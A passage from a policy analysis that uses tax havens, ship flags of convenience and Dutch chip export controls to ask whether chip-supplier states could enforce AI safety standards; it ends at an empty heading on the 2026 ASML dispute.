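In *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) found that tax havens were, on average, better governed than other countries. They had governance data for 33 of the 41 havens on their list. For each country, they averaged five World Bank scores: political voice, stability, government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. They left out a sixth score, for regulatory quality, because some of the surveys behind it include questions about taxes. The scores run from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a world average of 0. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

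Havens are also richer and smaller than most countries, so Dharmapala and Hines estimated the effect of governance while holding constant income, population, region and distance from the main capital exporters. For a typical country with under a million people, moving from Brazil's governance score to Portugal's raised the probability of being a haven from 24 to 63 percent.

Being a haven could also improve a country's governance, since haven money can pay for good government. To check this, Dharmapala and Hines used the origin of each country's legal system (British or French, for example) to predict its governance, because legal origins are much older than modern taxes. The link between governance and haven status was at least as strong under this method. But the method works only if legal origin affects haven status through governance alone, which is doubtful because English trust law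 is itself something havens sell. The published version, Dharmapala and Hines (2009), uses the more cautious word "association". Flystveit and Oyna's master's thesis measured degrees of financial secrecy instead of sorting countries into havens and others, and found no clear causal link to governance.

Dharmapala and Hines also offer a plausible reason for the pattern. A low tax attracts few investors if they suspect that the government will later raise it or seize their assets. Across 60 countries in 1999, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 7 percent more investment by American firms in the better-governed half, but with less than 2 percent more in the other half, where the effect could have been chance. States that register foreign-owned ships on easy terms average only 0.38 on the same index, perhaps because shipowners entrust less to the state than investors do.

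Havens attract customers with low taxes and a reputation for keeping promises to them. A government can have that reputation even if its rules do nothing to protect anyone else.

### How the blacklist emptied

The OECD published a report on harmful tax competition in 1998 and began listing uncooperative havens in 2000. By 2004, according to Dharmapala and Hines, 33 non-member jurisdictions had promised to be more open and to share information with foreign tax authorities, and five had not. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025) reports that by 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago was still listed, and that the OECD stopped publishing the list. The havens had to do little to get off it. The 1998 report had defined a tax haven by four features, but the OECD's later work dealt with only one of them, according to LSE Business Review's *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions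 on tax havens* (2016).

Many havens promised to act only if OECD members did the same. A state that fears business will leave would be expected to make this demand. The demand was also fair, because Switzerland and Luxembourg, OECD members that were themselves havens, refused to accept the project's results, and a Caribbean island that gave up secrecy alone could have lost its clients to them.

Researchers disagree about why the campaign faltered. Sharman, who did fieldwork and interviews in 22 countries, argues that the small states won through rhetoric. They said that sanctions would violate their sovereignty, accused the OECD of hypocrisy, and pointed out that an organisation devoted to free markets was attacking competition. The OECD eventually replaced "harmful tax competition" with "harmful tax practices". Tyrala (2020) thinks this explanation gives the small states too much credit,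 and argues that the campaign depended on the United States, which drove it under President Clinton and withdrew its support under President Bush. Palan also puts the withdrawal among the Bush administration's first acts. The two explanations are compatible, since good arguments help most when a powerful government is receptive to them, but the same arguments seem unlikely to have been enough against a determined United States.

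Blacklists can still work through reputation. Laffitte and Montagner write that the Cayman Islands and Mauritius, which rely on large institutional investors, changed their rules before they lost any money. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which relied more on individual clients, acted after the OECD and an anti-money-laundering body had both blacklisted it.

The European Union has kept its own blacklist since 2017, and its members must apply at least one of four penalties, such as a withholding tax on payments, to dealings with listed countries. In a study that Laffitte and Montagner review, Matthew Collin compared listed countries with similar ones that narrowly avoided listing. Listed countries became much more likely to join the OECD's negotiating forum, but Collin found no significant effect on offshore wealth, foreign investment or profit shifting. One reason is that the list covers minor places,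 where multinational firms report only about 1 percent of their foreign profits.

Ecuador had more success by acting on the havens' customers. In 2015 it introduced a surtax on firms whose ultimate owners were in blacklisted countries. Almost all of these firms switched to owners elsewhere, and they reported more profit and owed more tax. Ecuador didn't need any haven's agreement because the firms earned their money in Ecuador.

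### Where the money went after 2009

The financial crisis revived the campaign. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to do so, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach the target without conceding anything.

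Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how the treaties affected bank deposits in havens. They obtained confidential quarterly figures for 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, split by the depositor's country. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries agreed to share information in August 2009. They compared changes in deposits for pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with changes for pairs that had not.

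A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to worry about the treaties. If tax evaders owned half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders cut their deposits by about 22 percent. The two economists ran the same test on deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found no effect, so a general decline in the havens that signed treaties probably does not explain the result.

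Little of the money returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but money moved from some havens to others. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60 percent. Jersey lost deposits equal to 4 percent of the total in all havens, and Hong Kong gained deposits equal to about 2.5 percent. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in each haven with which it had no treaty. After the French-Swiss agreement, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

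Havens that cooperated more than their competitors lost business to them. This is the clearest evidence from tax and financial havens that business leaves a jurisdiction that raises its standards more than its competitors do. Each haven therefore had a reason to sign 12 treaties and then stop.

But most of the money did not move, probably because the treaties were weak. To request information, a tax authority had to name the person it suspected and give grounds for the suspicion. From 2006 to 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Johannesen and Zucman found no sign that owners of Swiss accounts declared more of their income after the treaties. These depositors stayed without complying, and a state can easily keep its customers when its new rule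 requires little of them.

### Automatic exchange

In the second half of the 2010s, more than 100 countries, including all the large offshore centres, began exchanging bank information automatically. A bank now reports the accounts of foreign clients to its own government, which passes the data to the clients' home countries without waiting for a request. In 2024 governments exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025).

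Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, studied the effect of automatic exchange in Denmark. They matched every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish authorities with data on the income, wealth and bank transfers of the whole population. They estimate that automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap, the tax that Danes were evading through foreign accounts. Some people declared their foreign income, and auditors caught others, but the largest effect came from people bringing their money home. After 2009, by contrast, the money had mostly gone to other havens.

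Unlike under the earlier treaties, reporting no longer depended on suspicion and nearly every haven took part, so evaders had few places left to hide money. The Danish study cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Denmark also has a capable tax office, and Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Still, 70 percent is a large result for a problem that governments had failed to solve for decades.

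The United States never joined this system. A 2010 law requires foreign banks to report their American clients and imposes a 30 percent tax on certain American payments to banks that refuse. The United States shares much less information in return. It could impose such a strict rule alone because hardly any large bank can do without the American market, whereas a small haven could never have done so.

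### A minimum tax with an exemption for American firms

Sharing bank data does not stop companies from openly booking their profits in a low-tax country. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax in each country where they earn profits.

Suppose a multinational group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. It pays the haven $5 million, and under the agreement its home country collects another $10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The haven could therefore raise its tax to 15 percent without increasing the group's total tax bill. In the model of exit, the haven's stricter rule has a compliance cost of zero, so it should not cause any groups to leave. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15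 percent for large multinational groups from 2025.

The minimum tax has gaps. Companies can exclude some profit from it, based on their payroll and physical assets, so governments can still use low taxes to compete for factories. Laffitte and Montagner want future blacklists to cover tax credits that governments design to undermine the minimum.

The United States then negotiated a larger exception. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the minimum to American firms, but dropped it after the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt those firms. In January 2026 the wider group of countries accepted the exemption. Multinationals with American parent companies are now exempt from the rules that let other countries top up low taxes on their profits. They still owe any minimum tax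 that a country charges on profits earned in its own territory, and the United States applies its own minimum to their foreign profits. But the American minimum averages those profits across countries, so a multinational can offset low taxes in a haven against high taxes elsewhere.

The exemption weakens the mechanism for American firms. A haven that stopped taxing them could once again save them money, because no other country would collect the whole difference.

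### Bermuda and Delaware

Bermuda, a small financial centre, raised its insurance standards to keep customers. Its companies are large sellers of reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own losses. In 2016 the European Union introduced Solvency II, which ties the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it takes. If the EU did not recognise Bermuda's rules as equivalent, Bermudian reinsurers risked having to post collateral in Europe, and insurance groups risked a second layer of supervision.

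Bermuda's regulator had spent years tightening its rules on capital, risk management and disclosure, and the European Commission recognised them in late 2015. The recognition left out captives, which are companies that insure only their own parent group, and Bermuda kept lighter rules for them. So it became stricter only where a rich foreign market demanded it, which is a limited version of the trading up that Vogel described. Reinsurance of life policies has since grown quickly on the island, and critics suspect that some American insurers send business there because they can hold less capital against it.

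Delaware went the other way. Most large American companies are incorporated there, and incorporation taxes and fees provide more than a quarter of the state's revenue, or about a third by broader counts. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation to Texas that year. Dropbox chose Nevada in early 2025, and Meta was reportedly considering leaving too.

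In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which makes it harder to sue over deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. For most such deals, approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders is now enough, though the courts had often expected both. The law also narrows the internal records that shareholders can demand to see. Shareholders challenged it under the state constitution, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026.

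Delaware acted after a few well-known companies left, although most stayed. This is close to the political drag effect that Vogel and Kagan described. The shareholders who lost protection had little say, because most shareholders of Delaware companies live elsewhere and cannot vote there. Some lawyers supported the bill because they thought the courts had become unpredictable, so fear of losing companies may not fully explain the law. The law did not end the departures, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a move to Texas in November 2025.

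Bermuda and Delaware both depend on companies that could leave, but strict rules helped only Bermuda's companies reach a market. A reinsurer that left Bermuda for a laxer island would have had a harder time selling in Europe, while a company that leaves Delaware for Nevada can still list its shares in New York and sell its products in the same markets.

### From bank deposits to chips

Havens attract clients through their laws, so Swiss banks lose part of what they sell when France learns what its residents hold in Switzerland. Nvidia goes to Taiwan for chips, which a Taiwanese law on AI use would not change, and it cannot leave TSMC just by filing paperwork. Raising standards should therefore be much harder for havens than for supplier states. Since most havens accepted automatic exchange of account information anyway, the fear that companies will leave is a weak excuse for a supplier state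 to avoid a modest AI law at home.

Rented computing is a closer match to offshore deposits, since developers can look for a data centre in another country, much as French depositors turned to Hong Kong. If only some host states require very large training runs to be reported, the results of the 2009 treaties suggest that some training will move to other states and the rest will stay largely because the rule is weak. The comparison is inexact because data centres can run out of free chips, whereas a bank can always accept another deposit.

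If such a duty only let a regulator ask about a named developer, it would have the same flaw as the French-Swiss agreement, because the regulator would already have to suspect someone. Requiring routine reports on every training run above a set size would work more like the automatic exchange of tax information.

The evidence on reputation is ambiguous. Dharmapala and Hines show that customers value a government that keeps its word, and chip customers, who hand over their designs and wait years for new capacity, probably value this even more than depositors do. But havens earned that trust while helping foreigners avoid tax, so Taiwan too can be a trusted supplier with or without an AI safety law. Strict rules brought Bermuda business because a large market asked for them. A supplier state would have the same reason to adopt strict rules only if a large market made AI safety a condition of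 buying its chips.

Havens raised their standards only under pressure from large countries that were losing tax revenue. Weak AI rules in Taiwan or the Netherlands have no visible effect on other governments' budgets, so those governments may never apply similar pressure. The campaigns against havens also went only as far as the United States allowed. It withdrew its support in 2001, stayed out of the automatic exchange of account information and won an exemption from the minimum tax for its own companies. A joint AI safety rule with a similar exemption for American companies would not cover most of the companies that train frontier models.

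## Did flags of convenience drive ship safety to the bottom?

A shipowner can change a ship's nationality almost as easily as a depositor can move money from Jersey to Hong Kong. But ships have to enter ports to do business, and the governments of those ports can inspect them whatever flag they fly. If competition between flags had steadily lowered safety standards, ships should have become more dangerous as more owners shopped around for a flag.

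### Choosing a ship's nationality

Every ship on the high seas must fly a country's flag, and that country's law governs safety, labour and pollution on board. Until recent decades, a Greek company's ship would almost always fly the Greek flag. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no real link to the country, so a Greek company can register its ship in Liberia even if the ship has no Liberian crew or lenders and never stops there. Critics call such a flag a "flag of convenience", a term the International Chamber of Shipping (2025), which represents shipowners, rejects as pejorative.

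The state earns a registration fee and usually a yearly charge based on the ship's size. It needs little to run a registry, not even a busy port. Private companies in the United States run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Owners get lower taxes, freedom to hire cheaper crews, lighter rules and often anonymity. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that campaigns against these flags, concedes in *Flag state performance* that their economic attraction is "undeniable".

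Governments tried to limit flags of convenience by treaty. A 1958 convention required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the phrase in 1982, but neither defined it. In 1999 an international tribunal ruled that the lack of a genuine link did not entitle other states to challenge a ship's registration. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant tonnage is now in open registries, according to *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025).

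### Why owners switch

The most detailed study of these switches is *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, a discussion paper by the economist Guillaume Vuillemey (2020). It reports that open registries held 19.6 percent of the world's container ship tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 percent in 2019. For all ships, the share rose from 42.2 to 75.4 percent. These figures count 50 countries as open registries. On the ITF's narrower list of 35, the share for all ships rose from 30.4 to 55.1 percent.

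The totals could have risen without any ship changing its flag, if owners who already used open registries had bought more ships. Vuillemey therefore traced the histories of all 1,715 merchant ships above 50,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) that went out of service between 2000 and 2019. The data record each ship's flag, owners and operator month by month. The average ship lasted 23 years and flew 2.7 flags.

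Vuillemey then compared each ship with itself over time, and did the same for each owner. A given ship was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly an open-registry flag in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners did switch flags, but this explains only part of the fleet-wide increase. The comparison does not adjust for ships getting older, so some of the 12 to 13 points may come from owners moving old ships to cheaper flags.

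There are two further tests of whether owners switch flags to save money. In the first, Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to move to an open registry when freight rates were low, after adjusting for the ships' age. The result was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. The second test covers companies that had just lost a ship at sea, which is largely a matter of bad luck and suddenly strains their finances. In the next three months, these companies were more likely to move their other ships to flags on the ITF's list. This result is weaker, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level and disappears with the longer list of countries.

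The freight-rate test is decent evidence that owners switch flags to cut costs, but a company short of money could be switching for lower taxes and cheaper crews rather than lax safety rules. To connect the switches to regulation, Vuillemey counted how many international maritime conventions each flag state had ratified by August 2020. On average, each new flag state in a ship's life had ratified fewer than the one before. But a state can ratify a convention without enforcing it, and a single count from 2020 cannot show whether the registries became stricter or laxer over the years.

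Undercutting is clearest at the end of a ship's life. Many owners sell an old ship to a dealer, who gives it a new name and flag for one last voyage to a beach in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers take it apart in dangerous and polluting conditions. The share of scrapped ships in Vuillemey's sample that had changed flags in their last three months rose from 4.9 percent in 2000 to 55.2 percent in 2019. Palau, a Pacific state with fewer than 20,000 people, supplied more than half of these last flags in 2019.

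Since the end of 2018, EU law has required large ships with EU flags to be scrapped at approved yards. An owner can avoid the rule by giving up the EU flag. Ports can do little about this, because a ship on its way to be scrapped has no more cargo to deliver.

### How ports enforce standards

Under port state control, states inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and can detain them. Twenty-six European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022. Asia, Africa, Latin America and other regions have similar agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

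Suppose a cargo ship flying the flag of Comoros, an island state off East Africa, is heading for Antwerp. The port authority looks up the ship's risk profile. HANSA's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* explains that this profile depends partly on how other ships with the same flag have done in inspections. A high-risk ship is more likely to be inspected. The inspector boards it and checks it against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Faulty fire doors are among the most common problems. If the faults are serious, the port detains the ship until the owner repairs them or commits to doing so. After repeated detentions, every port in the region can refuse it entry.

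Inspectors found faults on ships in 9,879 of the 16,474 inspections they made in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships in 688 inspections and banned 19 ships.

The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as the most a flag should have and allows a margin for luck. With *N* inspections over three years, a flag goes on the black list if it has more detentions than

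0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93),

and on the white list if it has fewer than

0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

Flags between the white-list and black-list limits are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so a 7 percent detention rate would have meant 401 detentions. Subtracting the margin of 32 puts its white-list limit at 369. Panama had 338 detentions, so it made the white list. Cameroon had 138 inspections, which put its black-list limit at 15 detentions. It had 44, so it was on the black list.

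A bad flag costs an owner money in several ways. Ships whose flags are not on the white lists tend to face more inspections, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026). Detentions in Vuillemey's sample lasted 2.2 days on average, so a ship that earns $30,000 a day (an invented figure) would lose $66,000. An owner might save more than that in a year by using a cheaper flag. Repairs, lost customers and the risk of a ban probably matter more than the lost time. The US Coast Guard (1995) reported that charterers, the companies that hire ships, paid more attention to safety records after it began publishing the names of owners and countries linked to substandard ships. The Coast Guard was judging its own programme, but charterers have good reason to avoid a ship that a port might hold with their cargo on board.

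The lists also give registries a reason to reject dangerous ships. Each detention counts against the flag as a whole, so accepting a few dangerous ships makes the flag less attractive to owners of safe ones. Liberia and Panama earn their money from thousands of ships, so the fees from a few dangerous ones are not worth the risk of losing those owners.

If only one port were strict, ships might just go to the port next door. Under the Paris MoU, each member commits to inspecting a certain share of ships and passing on the results, so an owner gains little by unloading in Rotterdam instead of Antwerp. Owners do try to escape a bad record. Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to change their flag, name, operator or owner in the three months after a detention. But every ship keeps the same identification number for life, so inspectors can still find its history.

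### A race to the middle

*Flagging Standards* (DeSombre, 2006) describes a race to the middle between open registries and traditional maritime states. Open registries raised their standards under pressure, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by setting up second registers, which exist alongside the national one and have looser rules, often on crews. DeSombre attributes this to the power of governments, international organisations and unions to shut low-standard ships out of the benefits of global trade. Ports could detain these ships, dockers and seafarers could take action against them, and importing countries could refuse certain goods they carried. *Racing to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows, 2009) describes ship safety regulation as a belated race to the top.

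DeSombre's account is compatible with Vuillemey's. Owners can switch flags to save money while the flags they switch to become safer, provided that ports punish the worst ones. The latest Paris MoU lists, in force since July 2026, look much more like a middle than a bottom:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
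| Germany | 457 | 8 | 1.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, though that is not a very high bar. Liberia and Panama had slightly higher detention rates than the average of about 4 percent for all flags, and much higher rates than Norway or Germany. South Korea is on the grey list despite a lower rate than Panama's, because a flag with few inspections needs a better record to rule out luck. Ships from the ten blacklisted flags accounted for 5 percent of inspections in 2025 and 20 percent of detentions. Some flags therefore do have poor safety records, but most ships that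 call at European and Canadian ports do not fly them.

The trend is less reassuring. Detentions fell from 3.87 percent of inspections in 2016 to 2.94 percent in 2020, then rose to 4.18 percent in 2025. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the increase and warned that shipping standards may be slipping. The rise doesn't prove that they are, because inspectors deliberately choose risky ships, and getting better at choosing them would also raise the rate. The number of blacklisted flags has fallen to 10, from the 14 reported in Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. But the lists include only flags with at least 30 inspections in three years, so a flag can drop off the black list because its ships visit Paris MoU ports less often.

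Accidents are a better measure of safety than detentions, and they have become less common over the last few decades even though the world fleet has grown. Ships under badly run flags still have more accidents, as do old ships, certain types of ship and ships in rough waters. The overall decline in accidents is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom in safety. It is weaker evidence that port inspections made ships safer, since ship design and navigation equipment improved over the same period. It also cannot show how safe ships would have become if owners had never been able to choose their flag.

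Competition between flags probably held down taxes and wages, which ports mostly leave alone, more than it held down safety. In late 2024, Paris MoU inspectors paid special attention to crew wages and employment agreements. They visited 3,863 ships and detained 30 over wages or agreements. Inspectors can check whether sailors receive the pay in their contracts, but they do not make a Liberian-flagged ship pay Norwegian wages.

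### Tankers that stay out of port

Port inspectors cannot check ships that never enter their ports. The shadow fleet consists mostly of ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It grew after Western governments capped the price of Russian crude at the end of 2022. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the fleet has about 600 tankers, or 17 percent of the world's tanker fleet, and has had more than 50 incidents. These ships typically avoid other countries' internal waters, where ports are, and transfer oil between ships at sea. Coastal states can do little about a tanker that is only passing by, because international law generally leaves control of it to the flag state.

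Many of these tankers began with open registries, and some registries welcomed them. Gabon's registry, run by a company in the United Arab Emirates, was the fastest-growing in the world by 2024 because of the shadow fleet. Other registries gave in to diplomatic pressure from sanctioning countries. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by CREA, a research group that tracks Russian fuel exports, reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel from their registers. Panama has cut the number on its register by almost two-thirds since May 2025.

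Owners who lost a real flag often turned to a false one. A ship with a false flag claims the nationality of a country that never registered it, sometimes with papers from a made-up registry. The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag* describes false registries moving from country to country as fast as governments can issue warnings. But a falsely flagged ship is legally stateless, and a warship may board it on the high seas. European governments began to use this power. They boarded and detained about 13 tankers off European and British coasts in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*, a news report on the CREA study.

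CREA counted 101 Russian shadow vessels with false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026, and attributes the fall to the detentions. The count fell by 56, so many more owners must have given up false flags than had ships detained. Many moved their ships to Russia's own register, which grew from 280 vessels to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026. Of the 107 ships that joined, 87 percent were already under sanctions. France detained the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025, and it reappeared in January with a Russian flag and a new name, *Phoenix*.

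A valid Russian flag protects a tanker from being boarded as a stateless ship, but doesn't make it safer. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage crew, which left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, counts many more false flags, with 587 on 25 November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). CREA counts only vessels in the Russian shadow fleet, while the IMO's database covers ships of all kinds around the world. The first case a government brought to the IMO, in 2017, involved illegal fishing off the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A ship keeps the label "false flag"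 until it registers somewhere else, according to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*.

Lloyd's List's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* reports that over 300 of the more than 500 falsely flagged ships in the database early in 2026 were oil and gas carriers in the shadow fleet. Even 300 is far more than CREA's count, presumably because it includes ships that carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The IMO also relies on governments to report cases, so its total can rise just because reporting improves. False flags may well have become rarer among Russian tankers and more common elsewhere.

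### What would count as a port for AI?

Ports limited how far ship registries could undercut each other on safety because shipowners needed to use those ports. AI developers likewise need customers and computing power. A government with a large market can ban a chatbot wherever it was trained, much as port inspectors in Antwerp can detain a ship from any registry. But a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally can stay out of that market, just as a shadow tanker can avoid ports like Antwerp.

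Computing power is harder to do without than a particular flag, so Taiwan and the Netherlands are much more like ports than flag states. After being sanctioned, the tankers that later joined the Russian register changed flags every three to four months on average. Nobody could replace TSMC that quickly, and probably not even within four years. The speed at which ships change registries, like the movement of offshore deposits, is therefore a better guide to rented computing than to chip supply.

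But supplier states would find it harder than ports to enforce a standard. Ports can act against a ship each time it returns, but a chip can run for years without going back to Taiwan. Refusing the next shipment hurts a developer that is still expanding but does little to one that already has the chips it needs. Port inspectors can also see a broken fire door and cite the convention it violates. Governments have no equally settled list of faults in an AI model, and a chip exporter cannot see how its customers train their models. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI, much as the Paris MoU rates flags, would need such a list first. A thief can also copy a model and leave no trace of where it came from, whereas a ship keeps the same identification number for life.

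Ports also lose very little by turning away an unsafe ship, because thousands of others will bring cargo. A chip supplier such as SK Hynix has so few large customers that South Korea would notice if a safety condition drove even one away. The most serious difference is political. Belgium can detain a Panamanian ship without worrying about its own defence, because Panama does not protect Belgium. If Taiwan held back chips from a careless American developer, it would punish a company from the country whose support it most needs.

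## How have supplier states behaved when told to restrict chip exports?

Since 2022, Taiwan and the Netherlands have both refused to supply some Chinese customers at the demand of the United States, which wants to slow China's progress in AI and advanced chips. A government that put its customers first would have refused the US demand. These export controls are the closest available test of the chokepoint argument because they can reduce a supplier state's sales, which a law on AI use at home mostly does not.

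### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

When ASML sells a lithography machine to a factory in Shanghai, the sale must comply with Dutch export law and may also have to comply with American law. According to CSIS, the US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad if they, or the equipment that produced them, are the direct product of US technology or software. The seller needs an American licence to ship these goods to a restricted buyer or country, even if they never pass through the United States. A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American content. If the US government sets that share at zero, the rule covers goods with even one American part.

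ASML can hardly escape either rule because of its ties to the United States, which Dylan lists in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. It builds its extreme-ultraviolet machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and the machines run on chips that American companies designed with American software. ASML gained many of these ties in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when it joined an American research consortium and bought the leading US lithography company. These deals gave it access to patents that its Japanese competitors lacked, and helped create both its monopoly and its exposure to American law.

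### The Netherlands, 2022 to 2024

Export controls have kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. The later negotiations were about an older type, deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. ASML dominates this market too, with Nikon as its only competitor.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chip-making equipment to China and urged its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too." CEPA, a think tank, described the Dutch as eager to please their ally but resentful of what they saw as bullying, and reluctant to lose revenue. President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023,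 and later that month the two governments reached a deal that they did not publish.

In June 2023 the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for ASML's three most precise immersion machines, effective in September. It then issued licences that allowed ASML to keep shipping them to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 deep-ultraviolet machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 percent.

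Chinese factories had months of warning, so a rule meant to cut sales of chip-making equipment to China at first increased them. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

American officials were angry when they learned of the shipments, and the Dutch government was surprised by how many there had been. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive in November 2023. In January 2024 the Netherlands revoked the licences for two of the three models.

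Meanwhile, in October 2023, the United States acted on its own and set the de minimis share at zero for somewhat less precise immersion machines, including ASML's 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced chip production. ASML then needed American permission to sell these Dutch-made machines to some Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control over the licences by adopting the American policy. It began to require its own licences for both models, and the American requirement no longer applied to them. The South China Morning Post reported that China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused Washington of coercing its allies.

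The Dutch gave way only in part. Fortune reported in April 2024 that Washington was pressing them to stop ASML from repairing machines it had already sold to China. According to Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis, *Silent Saboteurs*, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to control spare parts and upgrades, but not servicing. Servicing matters because a Chinese factory with well-maintained machines can keep improving its output even if it cannot buy new ones. ASML also kept China as a market, with Chinese buyers accounting for 70 percent of its immersion machine sales in 2024.

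### Did the Dutch act because of American pressure?

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks. The interviews support the view that the Netherlands would not have imposed these controls when it did without American pressure. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to." Another called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table."

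The former American officials said the United States had not used the rule sooner mainly because Biden wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fearing that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding ASML's machines, which is striking because no other company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. But stopping deliveries would have ruined ASML as well, and the United States could have retaliated in finance or defence.

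The interviews are limited evidence because they come from a few weeks' research and the officials are anonymous. Former American officials may overstate their own influence, and Dutch officials have a reason to blame Washington, since doing so makes China less likely to punish the Netherlands. Dutch views of China were also hardening anyway, so the government might have imposed similar controls a year or two later without American pressure.

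IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* goes further and claims that the US government brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. If this is true, the US directly used European security to get a decision on chip machines. But Dylan's account mentions no such threat, and the claim needs better evidence before it can be relied on much.

The Dutch may have got something in return. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers first, Lam Research most of all. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories do without extreme-ultraviolet machines. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, called the American sacrifice a "down payment." The Dutch complaint fits the prediction that a state afraid of losing business to rivals will ask them to act too. But the United States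 wanted those controls for its own reasons, so they are weak evidence of Dutch bargaining power.

### The 2026 dispute over ASML

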